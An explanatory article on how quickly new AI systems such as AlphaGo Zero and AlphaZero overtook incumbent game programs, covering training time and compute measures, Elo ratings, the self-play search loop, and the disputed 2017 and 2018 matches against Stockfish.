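# How quickly a new AI system can overtake an incumbent in a narrow domain

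## What counts as overtaking an incumbent, and how it is measured

In the best-known case of a new AI system overtaking the established leader in a narrow domain, AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and passed the leading chess program after four hours of training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported this result in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* in December 2017.

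IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for the next twenty years programmers kept improving chess engines (chess-playing programs) with knowledge that strong players had worked out by hand. A new system that surpasses those engines in four hours raises the possibility that the same could happen in another game, a branch of science, or perhaps ordinary paid work. Whether it could is mostly a question of fact, but "overtake" and "quickly" can each mean several things, and a figure like four hours is easy to misread unless both terms are defined.

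### Incumbents and closed tasks

The incumbent is the established leader in a task before the new system arrives. It may be a program, a human champion, or an engineering method that specialists have refined for years. In chess, the incumbent was a person until the 1990s. By 2017 it was Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. A new program that beat only the human world champion that year would not have overtaken the incumbent. In the board game Go, the best players were still human at the start of 2016.

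A new system overtakes the incumbent when it scores better on the measure that the field already uses. The result depends on which version of the incumbent is tested. It also depends on the hardware and thinking time, because a program usually plays better with more test-time compute, meaning computation spent while playing or answering, after training has ended. For the full evaluation of their chess program in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) ran each engine on the kind of hardware it was designed for and gave both sides the same time on the clock. That is a reasonable choice, but equal time does not mean equal computation, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for a different handicap.

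A closed task is one whose rules, permitted actions and measure of success are completely specified in advance. Chess is one of the clearest examples. Its rules determine which position follows from any move, when the game is over and who has won. The DeepMind team encoded the possible moves as a list of 4,672 entries and ruled out the illegal ones in each position. A computer can therefore run the entire task by itself, as often as its owner likes and much faster than two people at a board.

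A company manager, by contrast, has more possible actions than anyone can list, such as changing a price, hiring a rival's engineer, settling a lawsuit or dropping the main product. No rulebook gives the consequences, which depend on customers, competitors and courts, and the manager has to wait for them, since a financial quarter takes three months. The measure of success is also unsettled. Profit is an obvious candidate, but it is unclear what period it should cover and how much harm to the staff or the firm's reputation is acceptable. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), make a similar distinction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contrast "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" with open-ended problems whose rewards are many and seem ill-defined.

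A closed task can be difficult and can involve information hidden from the players. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, but the game's rules, bets and payouts are as fully specified as the rules of chess.

### Networks, training steps and chips

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes a result to the next layer. A training step is a single update of those weights after the network has processed a batch of examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists it as "iteration". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip first designed for drawing images. It does many calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed specifically for neural networks and has used in its data centres since 2015.

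TPUs differ in the work they speed up. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young, Patil and colleagues, 2017) describes the original TPU, which speeds up running a trained network but not training it. The number of training steps doesn't determine training time on its own, because batch size and the number of chips also matter. The four hours in chess correspond to 300,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

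### Training time, training compute and project time

Training time is the time elapsed from the start of a training run to when the system passes the incumbent, such as AlphaZero's four hours. Newspapers tend to report this figure, but it is not very informative on its own because a laboratory with more chips can often shorten it.

Training compute is the total computation spent on training. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations or in device-hours, one device-hour being one chip running for one hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI systems, gives the conversion in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*:

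operations = training time × number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of AI models. The guide gives even the group's most confident estimates a margin of a factor of three either way, so small differences in published compute figures mean little. Device-hours are easier to count but hard to compare across years, because a new chip performs far more operations in an hour than one ten years older. If a system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself (self-play), the total should also include the computation spent on those games.

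Project time is the calendar time from the start of the research effort to the victory, including the failed attempts and the engineering.

The time a new system takes to overtake an incumbent can be hours or years, depending on whether it is counted from the start of the final training run or the start of the project. Suppose a laboratory decides in January 2021 to build a program for a board game. Its researchers begin with a network that imitates human players, but after a year their program still loses to the incumbent. They spend the next fourteen months on self-play, but the program learns to exploit its own bad habits and stops improving. Engineers then spend most of a year making the software run on 2,000 chips at once. In March 2024 the team starts a new run with a better design, and six hours later the program passes the incumbent.

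The training time is six hours. The training compute is 12,000 device-hours, or more than sixteen months on a single chip. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak of 10^14 operations per second, the run took about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. The project time is three years and two months. With 4,000 chips, the laboratory might have cut the training time to a little over three hours, but the project would still have taken more than three years.

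Neither the hours nor the operations include the two failed designs. Epoch AI explains that published compute figures usually cover only the training of a system's final version. They are a fair guide to the compute needed to repeat the victory with a known method, but not to the compute needed to find that method.

Project time is hard to measure because someone has to decide when the effort began. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the program's ingredients to the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search (a way of looking ahead by sampling possible continuations) in 2006 and to a network that learned Atari video games from the screen in 2013. Researchers combined the two about two years later. Depending on the starting point, the work took a year or two, three years, or ten. The result still surprised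 experts, who had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

The same goes for learning chess, where AlphaZero's four-hour run came after more than twenty years of earlier attempts. Silver and his co-authors list several, including NeuroChess, a 1990s program that trained a neural network on handcrafted features of the position and won 13% of its games against the engine GnuChess. Giraffe, a 2015 program by Matthew Lai, who also co-wrote the AlphaZero paper, taught itself to play at about the level of an international master.

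Training time is still useful once a method works. By then its owners have done most of the project work, so the hours of a training run give a rough idea of how soon they could take on a similar task. But project time is a better measure of how much warning an incumbent gets, although outsiders may not hear of a project until it has succeeded.

### The Elo scale

If a task has no opponent, one can compare the new system and the incumbent directly, by their error or their cost on the same test. A game is more awkward, because a player's results depend on who sits across the board. The usual solution is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. Every player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers predicts the score between them:

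expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score is the average per game for the player with a rating lead of D, and it is ½ when D is zero. Each additional 400 rating points of lead multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten.

The formula also runs backwards. If a player has scored a fraction s of the available points, then s/(1 − s) equals 10^(D/400), and taking logarithms gives the lead:

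D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

Suppose a new program scores 64 points in 100 games against the incumbent, so its share of the points, s, is 0.64. Then s/(1 − s) is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, and the base-10 logarithm of that is about 0.25. Multiplying by 400 gives a lead of about 100 Elo points.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
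| 800 | 99% |

A hundred games is not many. If none of them were draws, chance alone would leave the true lead anywhere between roughly 30 and 175 points (a 95% interval). At the top of the scale the formula breaks down, since a player who wins every game has s = 1 and no finite lead at all. One remedy is to bring in opponents of intermediate strength, such as earlier versions of the same program. To trace AlphaZero's progress, Silver and colleagues held a tournament at one second per move among successive versions of the program and Stockfish, and fixed Stockfish's rating at its published value. The four-hour mark is where AlphaZero's curve crossed Stockfish's line. (Their paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would make a 100-point lead worth only 56%. This is probably a slip of notation.)

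Elo ratings are relative. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of players who produced it. An engine's 3,400 on one list can't be compared with a grandmaster's 2,800 on another. Occasionally, perfect play can serve as a fixed zero. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used this zero for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly. On that scale, a player rated −50 scores about 43% against a perfect opponent. Chess and full-sized Go have no such reference point.

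The scale also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Jones regards this assumption as Elo's central limitation. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If all pairs meet equally often, each player wins half their games and all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict an even contest in every pairing, but the same player wins every game in each pairing. If the rock player instead meets scissors ninety times and paper ten times, rock's rating rises sharply, though nobody has changed how they play. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves the general result that, without transitivity, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom.

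Elo can rank systems wrongly even when their results are transitive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that it also assumes leads add up, so if A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 ahead of C, A must be 200 ahead of C. They construct cases where a clear order exists and Elo gets it wrong. Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A beats both opponents, but over 100 games per pairing B collects 140 points and A only 110, so Elo ranks B first. A new system can therefore be rated higher than the incumbent and still lose to it, or be rated lower and win, so a direct match is useful as well as a rating curve. The risk is moderate for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, which the paper describes as mostly transitive, but the video game StarCraft II has real cycles.

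Finally, frequent draws shrink rating leads. A program that wins 64 games and loses 36 has a lead of 100 points, and so does one that wins 28, draws 72 and never loses, although many people would call the second program's superiority more complete. With 10 wins, 90 draws and no losses, the lead falls to 35 points. Silver and colleagues note this effect in high-level chess, where draws are far more common than in shogi or Go, and mention the old belief that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If that belief is right, the ratings of the best chess engines must converge as they approach perfect play. A 100-point lead between top chess engines may then reflect a larger difference in skill than the same lead in Go.

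## How self-play with search learns a game from its rules

Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero passed in 2017, used a design from the early 1950s. As Plaat recounts, Alan Turing proposed a chess program with two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that scores each position. Deep Blue used the same two parts. AlphaZero does too, but it learns from its own games how to evaluate positions and which moves are worth searching.

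### The design of a traditional engine

Programmers wrote the evaluation function of the 2017 Stockfish by hand. It scores features of a position, such as the pieces left on each side, king safety and pawn structure, and adds up the scores using weights that the programmers tuned partly by hand and partly by computer. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it is wrong by a whole queen, so the engine plays out pending captures and checks before evaluating.

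The search follows the minimax principle: each player picks the move with the best outcome for them, assuming the opponent will do the same. Searching every sequence of moves is impractical, because with about 35 legal moves per turn, three moves by each side already produce nearly two billion sequences. Alpha-beta pruning skips many of them without changing the result. For example, if the engine has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a knight, it can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies.

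Stockfish uses a book of openings, tables of perfect play for endings with six or fewer pieces, and many chess-specific rules for cutting some lines short and extending others. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero uses none of these. It also examines far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second in chess against Stockfish's 70 million, so it has to choose them well.

### The self-play loop

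In chess, the input to AlphaZero's network is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. Some mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven previous positions, and others record details such as castling rights. The network outputs a policy, p, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, v, which estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At the start of training the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

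Before each move in a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. A simulation is a single path through the tree of possible continuations, from the current position to one that the network has not yet evaluated. For every move *a* in the tree the program stores three numbers: P(a), the probability from the policy; N(a), the number of simulations that have passed through the move; and Q(a), the average value that those simulations returned. At each position on the path it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

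score(a) = Q(a) + k × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N(a))

The rule comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. The constant k sets the balance between the two. On the opponent's turn, the program applies the same rule with the values seen from the opponent's side.

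At the end of the path, the network evaluates the new position once. Its policy supplies P for the moves available there. The program then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and using the network's value to update the move's average. If the path reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. AlphaZero omits the step that gave Monte Carlo tree search its name, in which older versions estimated a position by playing quick, partly random moves to the end of the game.

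After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. If a move received 400 of the 800 visits, its probability is one half. During training, AlphaZero draws its move at random from π so that its games vary, and in a match it plays the most visited move. Before each search, it also mixes random noise into the policy at the current position so that no move is ruled out for good. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise had a weight of one quarter.

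AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position goes into the training data with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. Meanwhile, other chips train the network on recent games, and new games use the latest weights.

### A small search by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let k be 1, and let Q be 0 for an unvisited move. The value in each row below is a made-up network estimate from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C. The first visit to a move evaluates the position right after it, and later visits evaluate positions deeper in the search.

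| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value returned | New Q of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.28 | B | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.35 | B | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.32 | −0.28 | B | +0.4 | +0.2 |

In the first simulation the total number of visits is zero, so all three moves tie, and the example breaks the tie by choosing A, which has the highest policy probability. In the second, A scores 0.2 + 0.5 × √1 / 2 = 0.45 and is chosen again. This simulation goes one move further and finds a strong reply for the opponent, which lowers A's average to −0.2, so the search moves to B. By the fifth simulation C scores 0 + 0.2 × √4 / 1 = 0.40 only because it has not yet been visited, and a single visit lowers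 its score enough that the search moves away from it.

The visit counts are now 2, 3 and 1, so π is 33% for A, 50% for B and 17% for C. Without search, the network would have played A. With six simulations, a single bad estimate could have reversed the result. One reason to run 800 is to reduce the effect of individual errors.

### The loss function

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers it. For one position it is:

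l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value with the result of the game. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. After a draw, it would be 0.01.

The second term compares the policy with the search. It is the negative of the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the natural logarithm of the policy probability. In the example it is 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.01 if the policy matched the search exactly. Training therefore raises the policy's probability for B and lowers its probabilities for A and C.

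In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. The term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising individual positions. The constant c (unrelated to k) keeps the penalty small, and was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

The policy target is the full set of search probabilities, not just the move played. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tested both kinds of target in the game of Hex. The two networks were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, but the one trained on the full probabilities played about 50 Elo points better. This is probably because the full probabilities indicate which choices matter. If two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search splits its visits between them, and training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring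 the wrong one.

### Why the loop improves itself

Search chooses better moves than the network does alone, so its choices make useful training targets. Once the network has learned to imitate them, it can produce in one evaluation roughly what previously took hundreds. The next search starts from these improved policy and value estimates, looks further ahead along promising moves, and produces even better targets. The quality of play also improves, so the results of the games become a better guide to which positions are good.

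Search can make a program much stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. The gap was somewhat smaller during training, because the program had about 0.4 seconds per move in training games and five seconds when it was rated.

The network also improves the search. Anthony and his co-authors first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, then used the network to guide the same search. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain one, although evaluating the network made it half as fast. Doubling the simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. When they ran the whole loop, which they call expert iteration, the later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions playing with it.

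The rules keep this process from being circular, because they supply information that doesn't come from the program's own estimates. Even when the network is random, a search close to the end of a game can reach finished positions and score them correctly. The network can learn those endings first, and its values for them then help searches that begin a few moves earlier.

A new round of training may not produce a stronger network. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind therefore let a new network generate games only after it had won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero skips this test and still learns well. Progress stalls if the search no longer finds better moves than the network does, or if the network is too small to learn what the search finds.

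### From Samuel's checkers program to AlphaGo

Learning by self-play is almost as old as computer chess. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned this way. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, write that researchers later largely abandoned such systems, which scaled poorly and tended to develop eccentric strategies that failed against outside opponents.

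TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, revived the idea in the early 1990s. Its small neural network estimated the outcome of every position it could move to, and the program played the move with the best estimate. It used temporal-difference learning, adjusting the network's weights after each move to bring the previous estimates closer to the new one, and using the actual result at the end of the game. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a network given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, equal to an earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version, with hand-designed features added to its input and a shallow search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

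Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice force the program into a wide range of positions and ensure that even random players eventually finish a game. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He suggested adding randomness artificially, as AlphaZero does with its random choice of moves and its noise.

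Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon itself, together with self-play, explained much of TD-Gammon's success. They replaced temporal-difference learning with a much cruder method. They changed the network's weights at random, had the altered copy play the original, and moved the original's weights slightly towards the copy's if the copy won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program, which was well short of TD-Gammon's level but surprisingly good for such a simple method.

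AlphaGo added deep networks and tree search, though it still started from human play. As Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a policy network first learned to predict about 30 million human moves. On its own, this network beat the open-source Go program Pachi in only 11% of games, and further training by self-play raised the figure to 85%. A value network then learned to predict the results of 30 million self-play games. The networks played these games without search, which the program used mainly in real matches. The version that beat Lee Sedol was closer to the later loop, since its value network learned from fast games that the full program played against itself.

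AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and put search inside the training loop. Anthony and his colleagues independently developed the same loop for Hex, using roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On a 9×9 board, their program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier Hex champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

### What makes the learning fast

A board game's complete rules let a program simulate play exactly from any position. Without an exact simulator, a program must learn from real experience or from an approximate model. Tesauro gave the example of financial trading, where the learner may have only a fixed set of historical data. It cannot replay a past trade, selling instead of buying, to see how the market would have reacted.

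The training labels are free and correct, because the rules determine who won each game. They are still a noisy measure of any one position, since a player can reach a winning position and still lose, but over many games these errors average out. Where the rules don't supply a result, somebody has to judge the answers, and experts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. For thirty years, nearly all leading backgammon players chose the same move after certain opening rolls, and they abandoned it once TD-Gammon's analysis showed that another was better.

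Games can also run in parallel, which matters because generating them takes most of the computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play 44 million games of chess against itself and only 64 to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play those games. If each attempt at a task took a day, as a laboratory experiment might, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need 120 years to make 44 million attempts, so a system would have to learn the task from far fewer.

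Finally, self-play provides an opponent of matching strength at every stage. Pollack and Blair tested the alternative by training some of their backgammon networks against a fixed opponent. Learning was fast at first against a weak opponent but slowed as wins became routine. It started very slowly against a strong one because the learner hardly ever won. A network that played its own current version did better than either, since its chance of winning stayed near 50%. However, an opponent with the same habits may never exploit the network's mistakes. Tree search helps because it considers several replies to each move, not only the one the network would usually play.

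### MuZero: learning the effects of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves there, and recognise when the game is over. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, replaces all of this with a learned model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

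One part of MuZero's network converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward, such as points in a video game. The network also predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state, so the tree search can proceed much as in AlphaZero without consulting the rules. During training, MuZero runs its model through five consecutive moves from a game it has played, and compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with what the game and the searches produced. The loss has the same terms as AlphaZero's, plus one for the reward. The hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it doesn't need to look like a board.

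MuZero still needs the real game to practise on. The game supplies the legal moves in the current position, carries out the move MuZero chooses and returns the result. MuZero no longer needs a simulator that it can query about imaginary positions.

With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. In Go, searches using the learned model still matched searches using the exact rules at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. MuZero also set new records for average and median score across 57 Atari video games, but extra search during play helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Longer searches are of little use if the model's predictions drift away from the actual game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than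 for Go.

Another version, designed for cases where experience is scarce, uses the latest network to search past games again, which gives new training targets without any new play. It trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, still the equivalent of more than five weeks of non-stop play at each one. Its median score was 731% of a human tester's, against 431% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

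## The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero results in Go, chess and shogi

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind first used self-play with search at full scale in Go, where the incumbent was its own program, AlphaGo. An early version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, now called AlphaGo Lee, trained for several months and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training.

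The whole run took three days, 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. After three hours the program chased captures, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it understood the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and after 70 hours it could fight several connected battles at once. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

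After 72 hours of training, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero against the version of AlphaGo Lee that had played in Seoul, under the same two-hour time limits. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

Self-play from scratch only partly explains how quickly AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero also used a residual network, a design from image recognition in which shortcuts around layers make deep networks easier to train, and it computed policy and value in one network instead of two. To measure the effects of these changes, the team trained four networks on the same self-play games, one for each combination of old and new design. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about 600 more. By comparison, AlphaGo Lee was only about 600 points stronger than the version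 that beat Fan Hui. With the 2016 networks, self-play would probably have taken much longer to pass AlphaGo Lee, if it passed it at all.

To test the value of human games, the team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

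By the time of these results, AlphaGo Lee was no longer the strongest Go program. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and used some handcrafted features. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

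In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The 327-point gap between the top two predicts a score of about 87 out of 100, which agrees well with the match result. If the incumbent is the strongest program of the day, the relevant training run is the 40-day one, because the 36-hour figure is the time AlphaGo Zero took to pass a program that was already a year and a half old.

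### AlphaZero's three training runs

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of three games, with nearly identical settings. In shogi, the incumbent was Elmo, the winner of the 2017 computer championship. Elmo used the same kind of search as Stockfish. In Go, the team again used AlphaGo Lee as the benchmark to beat.

The table combines the figures in the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues with the revised Go figures from the final 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Each full run had 700,000 training steps.

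| Game | Program passed | Training time to pass it | Steps to pass it | Full run | Self-play games in full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go (2017 figures) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 34 hours | 21 million |
| Go (2018 figures) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 13 days | 140 million |

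AlphaZero overtook the incumbent fastest in shogi, where it also gained its largest lead. In 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, the fully trained AlphaZero won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 Elo points. In a later match with slower time controls, it won 91.2% of the games.

AlphaZero's Go result was weaker than it looks. It won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, and 61% in the later evaluation, but its opponent was the version trained for three days. Silver and colleagues chose not to repeat the much longer training behind the best AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero passed the reigning programs in chess and shogi, but its Go matches did not show whether it could beat DeepMind's strongest existing Go program.

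### Why there are two figures for Go

Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the two sets of figures on a computer Go mailing list and asked whether the change was a typing error. It probably wasn't. Each set is consistent with itself, so they look like the results of two different training runs. In the 2017 figures, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee 24% of the way through the training steps, and 24% of 34 hours is about 8 hours. In the 2018 figures, it did so 11% of the way through, and 11% of 13 days is about 34 hours, close to the stated 30.

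The two runs differed mainly in how many games they generated per training step, about 30 in the first and about 200 in the second. They generated games at roughly similar rates (about 620,000 an hour in the first run and 450,000 in the second), but the second run updated its network only about a ninth as often. With more new games per update, a network could plausibly need fewer updates to reach a given strength but still take more time.

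It is unclear why DeepMind changed the balance. The number of chips training the network fell from 64 in the 2017 account to 16 in the 2018 one. That would fit a slower rate of updates, but the chess and shogi runs took as long as before. The 2018 time is the better one to quote, and DeepMind used it in its own summary of the work. It is also much closer to the 36 hours that AlphaGo Zero needed to pass the same program.

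### What the four hours leave out

In the chess run, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the training games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 device-hours, or about 2.3 years on one chip. The 64 second-generation TPUs that trained the network added only 256 device-hours, although these chips were more capable. By the same calculation, passing Elmo took just under 10,000 device-hours of self-play, and passing AlphaGo Lee took 150,000 using the 2018 figures, or about 17 years on one chip.

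The former world champion Viswanathan Anand made much the same point in a webcast quoted by ChessBase (2017). He called the four hours "not too relevant" and guessed that the computation was equal to a laptop running for a couple of decades. According to the 2018 paper, a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, then a top graphics card. Anand's guess is reasonable because the laptop would only have to be about nine times slower than that for it to hold. He was more struck that the program had worked everything out from the rules.

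The four hours also exclude the research on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero inherited its type of network, its search and most of its settings from AlphaGo Zero, whose search DeepMind had tuned automatically using a preliminary training run. None of that work was specific to chess, though. The team used the same settings in all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and, in the 2018 account, the schedule for reducing the weight adjustments. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the chess result was not luck. Once DeepMind had a good Go program, moving into chess took few extra resources by its standards.

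Some early reports were also wrong about how long AlphaZero had trained before its match against Stockfish. Doggers wrote on Chess.com, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that it had won 64–36 after four hours of training. The version that played the match had trained for the full nine hours.

### The first match against Stockfish

AlphaZero's 64–36 score came from 28 wins and 72 draws. It played white in 25 of the wins. The score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. ChessBase gave about 130, which doesn't fit the score.

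DeepMind also had the programs play 100 games from each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero came out ahead in every opening overall, but as Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won 3 games, lost 7 and drew 40.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions almost immediately. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, sent Doggers a comment arguing that the score was not very meaningful. Each program had exactly one minute for every move, which made useless the work Stockfish's developers had put into recognising critical positions and spending extra time on them. The version of Stockfish was also a year old, and it ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested.

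Romstad's complaint about memory concerns Stockfish's hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed so that it doesn't analyse them again when it reaches them by another route. Its threads also share their results through this table. In the match the table had 1 GB of memory. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish examines about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, or roughly four for every byte in the table, so it must have been constantly overwriting useful results.

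ChessBase added that Stockfish played without its opening book or endgame tables, and that DeepMind had published only ten of the games, all of them AlphaZero wins.

AlphaZero used the 5,000 chips for training but played the match on one machine with four TPUs, while Stockfish had 64 threads, far more than a laptop. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was therefore wrong when he told Chess.com that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer and Stockfish had the equivalent of a laptop. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and the hardware was hard to compare because the two programs need different kinds of chip. Stockfish can't use a TPU, and AlphaZero would be very slow without one.

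Few of the critics doubted that AlphaZero was very strong, but it was unclear whether it would still have beaten Stockfish if Stockfish's own developers had set up the engine.

### The 2018 rematch

DeepMind answered most of these objections in the 2018 paper with a 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki it had a 32 GB hash table and endgame tables for positions with up to six pieces. It could also manage its own time, while AlphaZero simply spent one twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

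AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That is 574.5 points out of 1,000, and the Elo formula gives:

D = 400 × log10(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in the second match was about half as large as in the first. Treating the games as independent, the 95% range for the true lead is roughly 70 to 135 Elo points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%.

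The effect of the poor 2017 settings on the drop is harder to determine, because DeepMind changed several things at once. In a game of 60 moves, the new time limits gave each side more than three minutes per move. Strong engines tend to draw more often with more time per move, so the new limits would have reduced the lead even if Stockfish's settings had been perfect in 2017.

AlphaZero still came out ahead. It now lost a few games, but it won 96% of those that had a winner. Its lead was only 52 Elo points because most games were draws.

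### Hardware, openings and newer versions

In the 2018 paper, DeepMind also tested the hardware objection by repeating the chess match with less time for AlphaZero and full time for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. It lost only when it had a thirtieth (McGourty, 2018, *AlphaZero really is that good*). In shogi, it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

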